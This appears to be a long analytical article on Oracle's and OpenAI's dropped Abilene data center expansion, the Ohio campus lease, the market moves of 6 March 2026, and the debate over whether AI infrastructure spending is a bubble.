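The four Oracle campuses have 6.9 gigawatts of total power, more than seven times the size of Microsoft's project in Abilene. The Michigan campus may be why Oracle and OpenAI could do without the expansion. In September 2025, Oracle put the three campuses it had just announced at a little over 3.7 gigawatts, short of the 4.5 gigawatts in its agreement with OpenAI. The Michigan campus, announced a month later, has 974 megawatts. If these figures use the same measure, the four campuses total about 4.7 gigawatts without the Abilene expansion.

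These sites may not give OpenAI the replacement capacity any sooner. Epoch AI expects all four Oracle campuses to be finished in the fourth quarter of 2028. If the extra 600 megawatts comes last, OpenAI will get it about a year after Microsoft's buildings in Abilene open.

Local opposition could also delay some of the sites. Epoch AI noted resistance to the Michigan campus and a ban on future data centers in Lordstown.

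### The Ohio campus

In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had leased a campus in Pike County, Ohio, for 20 years from SB Energy, a SoftBank company. This commitment is much larger than the one it had declined in Abilene. The campus will have an IT load of about 8 gigawatts, or 12 times that of Microsoft's Abilene project. Headlines called it a 10-gigawatt campus because of its planned energy supply, which includes a $33 billion power plant, according to Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*.

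This can't be the capacity that Katti said in March was moving elsewhere, at least not in the near term, because the first 800 megawatts are due in 2028 and construction will continue until 2032. Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model* describes steady progress since March, but OpenAI acknowledged that the project still depended on permits, environmental reviews and financing. Still, the lease makes it hard to argue that OpenAI left Abilene because it expected to need less computing.

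It is unclear whether OpenAI can pay for all this. By Epoch AI's estimates of typical costs, a data center with 8 gigawatts of IT load would cost about $350 billion, including about $240 billion for hardware. OpenAI will start paying rent on each part only when SB Energy completes it, and plans to pay with revenue and money from investors. It therefore doesn't need the money now, but it will need either very fast growth or investors who are still willing to fund it.

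Besides OpenAI's promise, SB Energy has backing from Nvidia, which will be the only supplier of AI chips for the campus. Nvidia is investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy and providing credit support for the land, power and building shells of the first 4.25 gigawatts. Deutscher, citing the Wall Street Journal, adds that Nvidia has agreed to cover SB Energy's losses if OpenAI abandons the lease and no other tenant is found. If SB Energy then has to sell the site for less than its value, Nvidia would reportedly pay the difference, up to $105 billion.

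In Abilene, Oracle rents the buildings and would owe the rent even if OpenAI stopped paying Oracle. In Ohio, OpenAI is the tenant, and Nvidia takes on much of the risk that OpenAI won't pay. SB Energy and its lenders would probably not need such a large guarantee if they were confident that OpenAI could pay rent for 20 years.

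## What was already driving markets down that day, and how much did the Oracle news add?

The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, was already down about 1.1% on Friday 6 March when Bloomberg's headline about Abilene appeared at 3:11 p.m. in New York. It closed down 1.3%. The war with Iran and a bad jobs report had caused most of that day's losses, and a large private-credit fund had also limited withdrawals. The Oracle news hurt technology shares more. The Nasdaq Composite, which is weighted toward them, was down 0.9% just before the headline and closed down 1.6%.

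### The war and the price of oil

The United States and Israel attacked Iran over the weekend of 28 February and 1 March. Investors had little warning, since only days earlier stocks had recovered some losses on signs of progress in US-Iran nuclear talks, according to Bloomberg's *Stocks Pare Slide as Oil Whipsaws on US-Iran Talks*.

The fighting spread across the region during the week, and shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, a narrow waterway off Iran's coast, almost stopped. About 20 million barrels of oil, roughly a fifth of the world's supply, normally pass through the strait every day, along with 5 million barrels of refined products, according to LPL Research's *Weekly Market Performance* (2026). Gulf producers who can't ship their oil have to store it, then stop pumping once their tanks are full. Kuwait had begun cutting production at some fields by Friday. Qatar's energy minister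 warned that every Gulf producer might have to shut down within weeks, which could push oil to $150 a barrel.

Brent crude, the international benchmark, had closed at $70.84 on the Friday before the war. It passed $90 on the morning of 6 March and settled at $92.69, up 31% in a week. American crude rose 12% that day, to $90.90. Newsquawk's *US Market Wrap* (2026) attributes the day's rise to the Qatari warning, an Iranian attack on a US-owned tanker near Kuwait, and President Trump's demand for Iran's "unconditional surrender". Prices eased slightly late in the day after the Financial Times reported that the US would set up a $20 billion reinsurance facility for ships in the Gulf.

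Stock markets were erratic all week. South Korea's main index fell 12.1% on Wednesday, its worst day ever, then regained 9.6% on Thursday. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, which tracks 30 large American companies, lost 785 points the same day as oil climbed, according to Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2026).

Oil prices have stayed volatile since. Brent fell below $72 in early July but was back at $107.63 by 10 September as hopes faded that the war would soon allow oil to flow freely again, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. On 4 December it settled at $91.63, about a dollar below its price on the day of the Abilene news.

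### Why the Federal Reserve had no good option

On Friday morning the government reported that American employers had cut 92,000 jobs in February. Economists had expected a gain of 59,000. Unemployment rose from 4.3% to 4.4%. The government also revised December's figure to a loss of 17,000, so the economy had added an average of about 6,000 jobs a month over three months.

Some of the decline in employment was temporary. Health care lost 28,000 jobs, mainly because of a strike, and the weather had been unusually cold. But even without the health care losses, employers would have cut 64,000 jobs.

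The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, usually lowers interest rates when employment weakens, to encourage borrowing and spending, and raises them when inflation rises. Expensive oil raises prices and leaves consumers with less to spend on other things, so the Fed faced both problems at once. Cutting rates could have made inflation worse, while raising them could have led to more job losses. Economists call a stagnant economy with high inflation "stagflation". One strategist quoted in Michigan Public's *Oil surges to its highest price since 2023* (2026) said the jobs figures and the jump in oil prices would have traders worrying about it.

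Fed officials disagreed about what to do. Before the jobs report, Governor Chris Waller said higher gasoline prices were unlikely to cause sustained inflation, and asked why the Fed should "just sit on our hands" if the figures were bad. Cleveland Fed President Beth Hammack saw no imminent need for a change because inflation was still too high.

According to LPL Research, by Friday investors expected fewer than two Fed rate cuts in 2026, down from three a few weeks earlier. For the first time since April 2025, bond prices implied that investors expected inflation of more than 3% a year over the next two years. The yield on ten-year government bonds, which influences the cost of many other long-term loans, rose from 3.97% to 4.14% over the week.

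Oil, not the jobs report, caused that rise. After the report, investors expected slightly more rate cuts than they had that morning, and the ten-year yield ended Friday almost where it started.

### Withdrawals from private-credit funds

Private credit is lending by investment funds rather than by banks or through the public bond market. Some of these funds accept money from wealthy individuals, who can't sell their shares on a stock exchange. To get their money out, they ask the fund to buy the shares back. Most funds limit how much they will buy back each quarter, and this limit is called a redemption cap.

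BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, announced on 6 March that it was applying its 5% cap on withdrawals from the HPS Corporate Lending Fund. Investors had asked to withdraw 9.3% of the shares, worth about $1.2 billion, but the fund paid out only about $620 million. Bloomberg Law's *BlackRock $26 Billion Private Credit Fund Limits Withdrawals* (2026) gives the fund's size as $26 billion. That presumably includes loans bought with borrowed money, since the withdrawal figures imply that investors' shares were worth only about half as much.

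The cap was part of the fund's design. Corporate loans often run for years and are hard to sell quickly at a fair price. If the fund had to pay everybody at once, it might have to sell loans cheaply, and the investors who stayed would bear the losses. HPS, the BlackRock business that runs the fund, said it was providing cash within the fund's "designed parameters" and keeping the rest to make new loans while other lenders were nervous.

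But investors had asked to withdraw almost twice what the fund had promised to pay in a quarter, a sign that they were uneasy. The cap was also the first major case of a private-credit manager limiting withdrawals from a perpetual fund (one with no end date), according to Bloomberg Law's *Private Credit Gate-Crashers Are Forcing Funds Into Brutal Spot* (2026). Capping withdrawals may encourage more requests, because investors who expect to receive half of what they request can ask for twice as much. Others may ask to withdraw just to get a place in line.

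BlackRock's rival Blackstone raised its withdrawal limit from 5% to 7% that week, and the company and its employees invested $400 million so that the fund could meet every request, according to Reuters' *BlackRock limits withdrawals as redemptions rattle private credit fund* (2026). That avoided the embarrassment of turning investors away, but Blackstone can't keep putting in its own money if large requests continue every quarter. Blue Owl, another rival, had gone further than BlackRock and replaced withdrawals with promised payouts, so clients could no longer choose when to take their money.

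Investors had several reasons to withdraw money from private-credit funds. Some private-credit firms had lent to an auto parts supplier and a subprime auto lender, both of which went bankrupt in 2025. The funds had also lent heavily to software companies, which might lose business to AI. This second concern depends on AI working well, so investors who withdrew because of it were not betting against AI, though their withdrawals could still leave less money for AI data centers.

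Waller did not consider the problems in private credit widespread. The public bond market was also calm. The gap between the interest rates that companies and the government pay narrowed slightly that week, including for companies with weak credit. But shares in some financial companies fell sharply. KSL's *Stocks close down as oil spikes 12%, job market weakens* reports that BlackRock's shares fell 7.1% on Friday. Shares in the investment bank Jefferies fell 13.5% after the lender Western Alliance sued it over a missed payment on loans connected with First Brands, the bankrupt auto parts supplier.

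### What did this mean for data centers?

Oil affects data center construction mainly through interest rates. If expensive oil makes investors expect more inflation, they demand higher interest on new loans, and the Fed is less likely to cut rates. Developers borrow most of the cost of their buildings, so this matters a lot to them. On the $38 billion loan for Oracle's campuses in Texas and Wisconsin, one extra percentage point of interest would cost:

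$38 billion × 1% = $380 million a year

Over the loan's four years, that comes to about $1.5 billion. The true figure would be somewhat lower because developers usually draw a construction loan in stages and pay interest only on the amount drawn.

The ten-year yield rose 0.17 percentage points in the first week of March. An equal rise in the rate on $38 billion of debt would add about $65 million a year in interest. Construction loans from banks usually have a floating rate tied to a short-term benchmark, and the main American benchmark was 3.66% on Thursday, almost the same as the day before. Interest bills therefore hardly changed at first, but the developers lost the prospect of lower bills from Fed rate cuts. Each quarter-point cut would have saved them $95 million a year.

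The ten-year yield was 5.02% on 4 December, and investors put the chance of a Fed rate increase the following week at about 95%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). The yield was almost 0.9 points higher than on the day of the Abilene report, close to the full percentage point considered earlier. At that yield, a new $38 billion loan would cost roughly $330 million a year more than in March if lenders charged the same margin.

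The war can't explain why OpenAI turned down the Abilene expansion, because OpenAI reportedly did so weeks before the war began. It probably doesn't explain Oracle's decision either, because Oracle likely gave up the site on the weekend of 28 February, just as the first strikes took place and before markets reopened.

Private credit is more directly connected to data centers. Blue Owl co-owns the base campus in Abilene, and Blackstone had been considering a bigger role in Oracle's Michigan campus. A manager whose clients are withdrawing money may hold more cash and make fewer new commitments.

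This risk is easy to exaggerate because the big managers run many separate funds, and withdrawing from one that lends to software companies doesn't take money out of one that owns data centers. Reports on the HPS fund's withdrawals did not connect them with Abilene, and Blackstone still helped complete the Michigan financing seven weeks later. The withdrawals could make future fundraising harder, but there is no evidence that they stopped this expansion.

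### Before and after the headline

The Dow fell as much as 945 points on Friday morning but had recovered almost half of that by 11:45 a.m., according to the Associated Press' *Stocks fall after oil prices spike near a 2-year high* (2026). The day's low came more than three hours before the Oracle news, so the news can't have caused it.

LPL Research took its weekly figures at 3:04 p.m., seven minutes before the headline. Those figures and the closing levels in the Associated Press' *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 3/6/2026* (2026) show how far each index had fallen by then. The table also includes an early afternoon update from The Public's Radio.

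| New York time | S&P 500 | Dow | Nasdaq |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:45 a.m. | −1.0% | −1.2% | −0.8% |
| 1:45 p.m. | −1.1% | −1.2% | −0.9% |
| 3:04 p.m. | −1.1% | −0.8% | −0.9% |
| 4:00 p.m. (close) | −1.3% | −0.9% | −1.6% |

Before Bloomberg's headline about the dropped expansion appeared, the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq had barely moved for more than three hours, and the Dow had been recovering. After it appeared, Oracle's shares went from a gain to a loss for the day, and Nvidia and AMD fell to their lowest prices of the session, according to Kawa's *Oracle drops after report that it and OpenAI scrapped plans*. Awesome Capital's *Oracle & OpenAI Scrap Texas Data Center Expansion Plan* (2026), a repost from the financial blog ZeroHedge, adds that Oracle lost its gains within minutes and that Nvidia was down as much as 2.5%.

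CNBC reported at 3:40 p.m. that Oracle's existing plans with OpenAI were on track. Three minutes later, Newsquawk's *Existing plans for Oracle's (ORCL) data centre project with OpenAI* (2026) reported that Oracle and other AI shares were rising on the news. The rebound suggests that some traders had sold because they thought Oracle and OpenAI were abandoning more than the expansion. Newsquawk wrongly wrote in its summary of the day that CNBC had "refuted" Bloomberg.

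The rebound did not last for Nvidia, which closed down 3.0%, below the low it reached just after the headline. But Nvidia was already falling before the Oracle news, and news outlets had reported the previous day that the US government was considering new restrictions on chip exports.

Oracle's stock fell 1.2% that day, slightly less than the S&P 500. Stoculator's *Oracle Corporation (ORCL) NYSE* (2026) gives its high for the day as $159.19, 2.8% above Thursday's close. It finished at $152.96, about 4% below that high. This 4% drop is probably the most the report cost Oracle's shareholders that afternoon, and part of it may have happened before 3:11 p.m.

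Some smaller companies that depend on data center construction did much worse. Bloom Energy, which makes fuel cells that can power data centers, fell 15%, and the developer Applied Digital fell 10%. *Oracle, OpenAI Scrap Texas AI Data Center Expansion Plans; Meta Eyes Site* (Suresh, 2026) attributes both declines to the news but doesn't specify how far the shares had fallen before it. The effect on CoreWeave is clearer, because its shares were up on the day until the headline and closed down 2%.

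Investors were not selling everything connected with AI. The chip company Marvell rose 18.4% that Friday after forecasting higher revenue than analysts expected. When LPL Research took its figures, technology shares in the S&P 500 were up 0.7% for the week, while the index as a whole was down 1.75%.

### How much of the fall was due to Oracle?

Between 3:04 p.m. and the close, the Nasdaq lost another 0.65 percentage points, the S&P 500 another 0.27 and the Dow another 0.13. If the Oracle news caused all of this late decline, it accounted for about 40% of the Nasdaq's loss that day, 20% of the S&P 500's and 14% of the Dow's.

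These shares of the day's loss are probably too high because investors had other reasons to sell late on a Friday. Markets would be closed for the weekend during a war, and bad news could have sent oil much higher on Monday. The Russell 2000, an index of smaller companies that mostly have little to do with AI, lost another 0.3 percentage points over the same period. If the Nasdaq would have fallen by that much without the Oracle news, the news took about 0.35 percentage points off it, or a little over a fifth of the day's loss.

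The Oracle news therefore probably caused between a fifth and two fifths of the Nasdaq's fall, and at most a fifth of the S&P 500's. The effect could have been larger only if stocks would otherwise have rallied in the last hour. That is possible, since the Dow had recovered from its morning low, but the Nasdaq and S&P 500 showed no sign of rising in the early afternoon.

Still, more than half of the Nasdaq's 1.2% loss for the week came in the last hour of trading. Investors had been worrying about oil for five days, and the Oracle news was the only major new development at that point.

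Oracle's shares fell slightly further on Monday and Tuesday, to $149.40. On Wednesday, after the company published its quarterly results, they rose 9% to $163.12, above their high on the day of the Abilene report.

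## Why did commentators take the report as a sign that the AI boom was failing?

Oracle's share price recovered within days, but commentators kept arguing about what the report meant. *Oracle Tamps Down AI Data Center Concerns With Big Earnings Beat*, in the property trade publication Bisnow, says that some high-profile investors took the story as a sign of uncertain demand and wary lenders. According to Computing's *Oracle and OpenAI Texas AI datacentre expansion stalls amid financing concerns*, the story raised further questions about whether big tech companies could sustain their spending on AI.

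### The newsletter's argument

The fullest version of the pessimistic case came that Friday from quoththeraven, in *AI*, a post in a financial newsletter. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The boom assumed that demand for computing would keep growing, that loans would always be available and that gigawatts of electricity would somehow appear.
2. The expansion of a flagship site had now lost its tenant.
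3. Nvidia, which sells the chips, was paying to help find another one.
4. Money was getting more expensive, because interest rates were above inflation and private credit was under strain.
5. Construction might therefore be getting ahead of demand.

quoththeraven conceded a lot. The post says the news is "not a catastrophe", that the base campus is still under construction and that the 4.5-gigawatt agreement is intact. It even allows that demand may grow as fast as the industry expects. It ends by asking what would happen if the market's most crowded trade had "just developed its first real crack", without claiming that it had.

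Nobody had signed a lease for the expansion, so it had not lost a tenant. quoththeraven also treated OpenAI's "changing needs" as a euphemism for the project no longer making financial sense, but offered no evidence beyond the Bloomberg story.

Nvidia's deposit fits the argument poorly, because the company's fear of losing the site to AMD makes sense only if somebody might have filled the site without Nvidia's help.

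The point about interest rates is also weak. The Federal Reserve began raising rates from near zero in March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so almost all of the AI building boom happened after borrowing had become more expensive. The Fed's rate was lower in March 2026 than it had been in 2023 and 2024. Credit had become more expensive for Oracle in particular, but that is a narrower problem.

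quoththeraven was on firmer ground in writing that data centers cost tens of billions of dollars and that the companies renting them eventually need revenue to match. That is a serious risk for the industry, but one customer's choice between two sites says little about it.

### Burry and the fiber-optic boom

quoththeraven also cited Michael Burry, the investor famous for betting against the American housing market before 2008. In November 2025 Burry had argued that AI companies were repeating the mistakes of the dot-com era. Telecom companies back then spent tens of billions of dollars on fiber-optic cable because they believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, as Dubach, in *Michael Burry's $379 Newsletter*, recounts. Traffic did grow, but too slowly to fill the cables.

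Cisco sold much of the equipment for those networks. Its shares rose 3,800% between 1995 and 2000 and then lost more than 80% of their value (Rogelberg, 2025, *'Big Short' investor Michael Burry warns Nvidia is the Cisco equivalent*). The investor Michael Burry thinks Nvidia is in the same position today. He doesn't accuse Nvidia of fraud, and Cisco's technology was useful too. He attributes the end of the dot-com boom to "catastrophically overbuilt supply and nowhere near enough demand" (quoted in Carroll, *'Big Short' investor Michael Burry on why he's short-selling Nvidia stock*).

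Burry also argues that companies spread the cost of their chips over too many years. A company that buys $30 billion of chips and writes them off over six years records an annual cost of $5 billion. If the chips are useful for only three years, the annual cost should be $10 billion, and the company is overstating its annual profit by $5 billion. Nvidia replied that chips it released in 2020 were still in heavy use.

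Three days before the Abilene report, Burry (2026) repeated in *Foundations* that he expected AI to disappoint investors. By May he accepted that demand for Nvidia's chips was strong, but *The Heretic’s Guide to AI’s Stars Part III* (Burry, 2026) described that demand as distorted by a phase of training and benchmarking "that will not last". This version of his argument is harder to test, because full data centers in 2026 would be consistent with it.

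Critics of the comparison point out that AI computing is scarce. wsissener, in *THE BIG SHORT IS THE WRONG SCRIPT*, argues that bubbles produce surpluses while real demand produces shortages. The venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz contrasts Microsoft and Amazon, which reported shortages of AI capacity in 2025, with fiber networks that used less than 0.002% of their capacity in 2000. That percentage exaggerates the contrast, because it seems to be based on what the fiber could have carried with better equipment, not on how much of the network stood idle. Tunguz also writes that the fiber could have become 60,000 times faster, and one divided by 60,000 is just under 0.002%.

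Shortages can also come just before a glut. Cisco struggled to get enough components in 2000, then wrote off more than $2 billion of excess inventory in 2001.

AI chips also have a shorter useful life than cables. *AI Bubble Is Ignoring Michael Burry's Fears* (Bryant, 2025) puts it at perhaps five years. Telecom companies could leave cable in the ground until traffic caught up, but the owner of idle chips loses most of their value while waiting. However, a surplus of chips would disappear sooner as they wore out or became obsolete.

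The dropped expansion does little to support Burry's argument. He warns about companies building capacity that nobody uses, but here the companies decided not to build. If customers regularly turned down unneeded space before construction started, the risk of a glut would be lower.

### Chips that age before the power arrives

Deirdre Bosa of CNBC instead concluded that Nvidia was releasing chips too quickly for even the biggest data center deals to keep up. Smith warned in *CNBC’s Deirdre Bosa Warns Oracle Investors* that Oracle could therefore spend money on projects its customer no longer wanted.

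Smith considered this much more dangerous for Oracle than for Microsoft, whose quarterly revenue of $81 billion was about five times Oracle's. But Smith exaggerated what had happened in Abilene by writing that Oracle had already taken on the debt and ordered the hardware. That was true of the base campus, but there is no sign that Oracle had done either for the expansion.

A customer who insists on newer chips still wants computing power, so Bosa's argument doesn't imply that demand is weak. That preference would threaten the boom if customers also abandoned the chips already running, because owners and lenders expect those chips to earn money for years, but OpenAI kept its Blackwell chips in Abilene.

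### Oracle's dependence on OpenAI

Ed Zitron, whose newsletter is fiercely critical of the AI industry, had been warning about Oracle before the Abilene news. In *The Hater's Guide to Oracle*, he argues that OpenAI can't afford its $300 billion contract and that nobody else would need so much computing if it failed.

Some of his comparisons are misleading. He writes that OpenAI would have to pay Oracle four times the $75 billion annual revenue of Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, but this compares five years of payments with one year of revenue. OpenAI would owe about $60 billion a year, or 80% of Azure's revenue, which is still an extraordinary amount for one customer.

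In *How OpenAI Kills Oracle*, published in late April, Zitron estimates that Oracle is developing 7.1 gigawatts for OpenAI, which would bring in about $75 billion a year. He doubts that Oracle can recover its costs before the chips are obsolete. To check this, the table compares two annual revenue figures, his $75 billion and the $60 billion implied by the contract, with his hardware cost of $30 million per megawatt and the annual rent implied by Oracle's lease commitments.

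| Over five years | If OpenAI pays $75 billion a year | If OpenAI pays $60 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| Payments to Oracle | $375 billion | $300 billion |
| Hardware | $213 billion | $213 billion |
| Rent | $65 billion to $85 billion | $65 billion to $85 billion |
| Left for electricity, staff and interest | $77 billion to $97 billion | $2 billion to $22 billion |

Oracle could probably make a profit in the first case but not in the second. These figures are inconclusive, because the hardware would cost about $50 billion less if the 7.1 gigawatts is total site power, but they suggest that Oracle has little room for error even if OpenAI pays in full.

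A bigger concern is whether OpenAI can pay for its commitments. Zitron lists $250 billion to Microsoft, $138 billion to Amazon, $22.4 billion to CoreWeave and $20 billion to the chip company Cerebras. With Oracle's $300 billion, the total is about $730 billion, not counting Google. He cites a report in The Information that OpenAI expects to lose more than $167 billion by the end of 2028. If OpenAI ran out of money, several of the largest cloud companies would lose a major customer at once, so its finances are a risk to the whole boom.

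Zitron's predictions about construction have been too pessimistic. His sources told him the base campus could not be finished before April 2027, but Oracle had delivered six of the eight buildings by September 2026. His summary of the Wall Street Journal's April report is still useful because it explicitly links the lenders' reluctance to the extra capacity in Abilene.

### Suppliers that finance their customers

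quoththeraven's joke about Nvidia paying to find its own customers belongs to a wider criticism of "circular" financing. Suppose Nvidia invests $10 billion in OpenAI, OpenAI uses it to rent computing from Oracle, and Oracle spends it on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia reports $10 billion of sales. At the 75% profit margin given in Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal* (2026), the chips cost it only $2.5 billion to make. Nvidia also owns a stake in OpenAI. Sales look strong, but no money has come from outside the circle.

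Lucent, a maker of telephone equipment, is the usual warning about lending to customers. Tunguz writes that it committed $8.1 billion in financing to its customers, 24% of its annual revenue. After investors stopped funding small telephone companies in 2001, dozens of those companies went bankrupt. Lucent lost its customers and much of the money it had lent them, and its revenue fell 69% in three years.

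In October 2025 Tunguz put Nvidia's direct investments at $110 billion, or 67% of its revenue. Of that, $100 billion was a planned investment in OpenAI, to be made in ten stages as data centers were built. Counting it makes Nvidia look much worse than Lucent, but without it the total falls to $10 billion, or 6% of revenue. Nvidia argued that its investments were small compared with its revenue and that AI startups raised most of their money elsewhere.

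Nvidia's customers are also richer than Lucent's were. Its four largest generated $451 billion of cash from operations in 2024, according to Tunguz, whereas many of Lucent's were quickly spending borrowed money. The large customers' cash flow is less reassuring about the smaller ones. Zitron's *The Hater's Guide To Circular Financing (Part One)* cites a Bank of America analyst who said that Nvidia's sales to smaller cloud companies, governments and businesses running their own hardware were about as large as its sales to hyperscalers.

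The criticism became more serious in July 2026, when the Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg reported that Nvidia might guarantee $250 billion for OpenAI's Ohio campus. The Journal later described a much smaller guarantee of up to $105 billion. Financial Times' *Nvidia’s chips may be novel, but its ‘circular financing’ isn’t* (2026) explains that guarantees are riskier than shares because a guarantor has to pay a failed company's debts, while a shareholder loses only the investment. The column describes this risk as distant for Nvidia, which has $80 billion of liquid assets and generates about $200 billion of cash a year.

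Abilene is a poor example of circular financing. Nvidia's $150 million went to Crusoe, and Meta and Microsoft, the two companies that considered the site next, could pay for chips themselves. The Ohio campus is a much better example because its developer needed Nvidia's support to borrow on good terms against OpenAI's rent.

### The replies in March

The Information's best evidence that demand was not cooling was Oracle's plan to use the site for another AI company.

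Other commentators, including Tom's Hardware and the analyst Ben Pouladian, thought OpenAI was sensible to wait for better chips. Pouladian saw the decision as disciplined use of capital in a very competitive market for sites. TBPN Digest's *Oracle and OpenAI drop Stargate expansion lease* (2026) reports his view but also states that Meta took over the lease the same day, which never happened. On 9 March the site had an interested company but no new tenant, so Pouladian's claim about competition was still unproven.

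A third group blamed Oracle. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, had made this case in December 2025, after Blue Owl decided not to invest in the Michigan campus. "The bubble was always Oracle and CoreWeave and to some extent OpenAI," he said in Axios' *Why Oracle keeps sparking AI-bubble fears* (2025). He welcomed investors' doubts about these companies as a sign that the market was becoming more rational. According to Bisnow, Oracle's debt was 432% of its shareholders' equity, compared with 11.4% for Alphabet.

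Paul Kedrosky, a venture capitalist, told Axios that Blue Owl's withdrawal was part of a "broader repricing of risk" that would spread to other companies. The dot-com crash offers some support for this, because the weakest telephone companies failed first and their failures then hurt their suppliers. Even if Oracle was the problem in Abilene, the rest of the industry could still have been at risk.

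Oracle responded with its quarterly results on 10 March, which showed that its cloud infrastructure revenue had grown 84% in a year, up from 68% growth the previous quarter. Magouyrk said demand exceeded supply, and Oracle reported a gross margin of 32% on the AI capacity it had delivered that quarter. Zitron had earlier put the margin at minus 100%. Gross margin excludes interest, a large cost for Oracle, but the gap is too wide for interest to explain.

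The price of insuring Oracle's debt fell to its lowest since early February. Jacob Bourne of the research firm Emarketer called Oracle "the canary in the coal mine" and said the results suggested that AI spending was healthy. His reading was somewhat generous, because a quarter's revenue comes mostly from contracts signed earlier and could keep growing for a while after new demand had weakened.

### Four ways to tell the explanations apart

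On 6 March, weak demand for AI computing, a tenant with weak credit or a bad schedule at the site could each have explained the dropped expansion. If each leads companies to drop an option equally often, the news alone should not have changed anyone's view of how likely one explanation was relative to another. Bloomberg also reported that Meta was interested in the space, which was slight evidence against weak demand.

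The explanations do make different predictions about what would happen next.

| | Weak demand | Weak tenant | Bad schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the site stay empty? | Probably | No, a company with better credit takes it | No, a company that can wait takes it |
| Do large buyers cut capex? | Yes | No | No |
| Can Oracle still raise money? | With difficulty, like other AI borrowers | With more difficulty than other AI borrowers | Yes |
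| Do customers abandon signed contracts? | Yes | Some may leave Oracle | No, but openings may slip |

*OpenAI, Oracle Cloud stop expanding further on Stargate data centre* (Shih, 2026) cited reports on 24 March that Microsoft had leased the site, which are evidence against weak demand as the reason the expansion was dropped. They don't show whether the reason was Oracle's credit or the schedule, since Microsoft had better credit and was also willing to wait.

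Capex is a broader measure than one dropped expansion because it covers thousands of decisions. Companies' plans for the following year matter more than their current spending, which partly reflects orders they placed months earlier. Capex can also rise because chips cost more, without any increase in computing. Telecom companies kept spending heavily until shortly before their crash, so rising capex would show that the boom was continuing but not that Burry was wrong about how it would end.

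Oracle's borrowing costs are more informative than whether it can borrow at all. Investors would be worried about Oracle if its costs rose while those of other technology companies stayed level, and about AI more generally if they all rose together. Investors can also check Oracle's claim in March that it had funding for more than 90% of the 10 gigawatts it planned to add over three years, and that it could pay for the rest without more debt or new shares.

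Broken contracts would be the strongest evidence of weak demand. OpenAI could drop the expansion at little cost, but a company that breaks a signed contract may owe years of payments. It will normally break one only if it needs far less computing than it expected or has run out of money. This evidence would probably come late, though, because companies can renegotiate in private first and OpenAI's $300 billion contract with Oracle doesn't begin until 2027.

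## Did AI spending fall in the nine months after the report?

AI spending rose. In the three months to the end of August 2026, Oracle spent $28.5 billion on capex, more than three times as much as a year earlier, and Microsoft was reportedly planning to triple its data center capacity. AI shares still fell sharply in the autumn, and Oracle paid much higher interest when it borrowed again in November.

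Oracle's shares fell in June after the company overshot its spending plan and jumped in October after it told investors when its spending would peak, so share prices did not simply follow spending.

### What the largest buyers planned

In December 2025, forecasts put the biggest technology companies' spending on AI in 2026 at more than $700 billion, according to Axios' *Tech giants swing from AI darlings to debt doubts*. Companies such as Meta, Google and Oracle also borrowed more, issuing $121 billion of investment-grade bonds in 2025, up from $17 billion the year before, according to Bank of America.

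The clearest figures since the report are for Oracle and Microsoft. Oracle's come from its own results and from a regulatory filing cited in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Oracle Q1 FY2027* (2026). The figure for its planned capital spending this fiscal year comes from media reports cited in *甲骨文，大涨10%* (2026), by the Chinese financial news agency 财联社. Microsoft's figures come from *‘Business as Usual’ in AI. Microsoft, Oracle & SpaceX. ARD #161* (Parekh, 2026), which summarizes a Bloomberg article from September.

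| | Starting point | Latest result or plan |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle, annual capex | $50 billion planned for the year to May 2026 | $55.7 billion spent that year; $90 billion to $95 billion reportedly planned for the next |
| Oracle, quarterly capex | $8.5 billion, June to August 2025 | $28.5 billion, June to August 2026 |
| Microsoft, annual capex | $145 billion in the year to June 2026 | Analysts expect more in the year to June 2027 |
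| Microsoft, data center power | About 12 gigawatts in September 2026 | More than 38 gigawatts by 2032, a figure Microsoft disputes |

Microsoft's plan covers buildings it owns or leases, but not the computing it rents from companies such as CoreWeave. About 2 of its 12 gigawatts currently run AI chips. Under the plan, that would grow to nearly 13 gigawatts in 2032, about a third of the total. Databases and other ordinary software would use most of the 26 gigawatts Microsoft plans to add.

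Parekh estimates that 38 gigawatts would cost close to $2 trillion, at $50 billion per gigawatt, but 12 of those gigawatts already exist. The other 26 would cost $1.3 trillion at that rate, though the actual cost would probably be lower because ordinary servers are cheaper than AI chips.

Microsoft told Bloomberg after publication that the planning numbers were inaccurate, but would not give the right ones, so the $145 billion it has already spent is better evidence than the plan. That is more than five times what Epoch AI estimates the Abilene expansion site would cost ($25.5 billion).

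According to Bloomberg, many people inside Microsoft now view its pause on data center projects in early 2025 as a mistake. The company has since restricted new cloud subscriptions in some busy regions, and a large Chinese retailer took its business to Oracle instead. The pause did not mean demand was weak, even though Microsoft is a much bigger buyer than Oracle and the pause affected far more than one site.

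The evidence for the other large buyers is less precise. Parekh writes that Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta have together committed almost $2.5 trillion but doesn't say over how many years, so the figure is hard to compare with the $700 billion forecast for 2026. Google's $17 billion commitment in Wyoming in November suggests that Google, at least, was still starting large projects.

Parekh puts OpenAI's commitments to buy computing at more than $750 billion and those of Anthropic, a rival AI developer, at $517 billion. The payments are spread over many years, and neither company has the money yet. But a second customer of that size makes the boom somewhat less dependent on OpenAI than it looked in March.

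### Oracle's results from March to September

Oracle published quarterly results four days after the Abilene report. Oracle (2026) kept its capital spending forecast for the year to May at $50 billion and raised its revenue forecast for the following year to $90 billion, compared with the $67 billion it expected for the current year. Dropping the expansion had not changed that year's spending plan, but Oracle would have bought most of the chips for the site later anyway. Its shares rose almost 13% the next day, according to Bisnow, before losing part of the gain.

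The table shows what happened to Oracle's finances afterward. Fortune (2026) gives the free cash flow figure for February. The cash figures for August follow from Oracle's annual and latest quarterly results.

| | To February 2026 | To May 2026 | To August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash from operations, past four quarters | $23.5 billion | $32.0 billion | about $47 billion |
| Capex, past four quarters | about $48 billion | $55.7 billion | about $76 billion |
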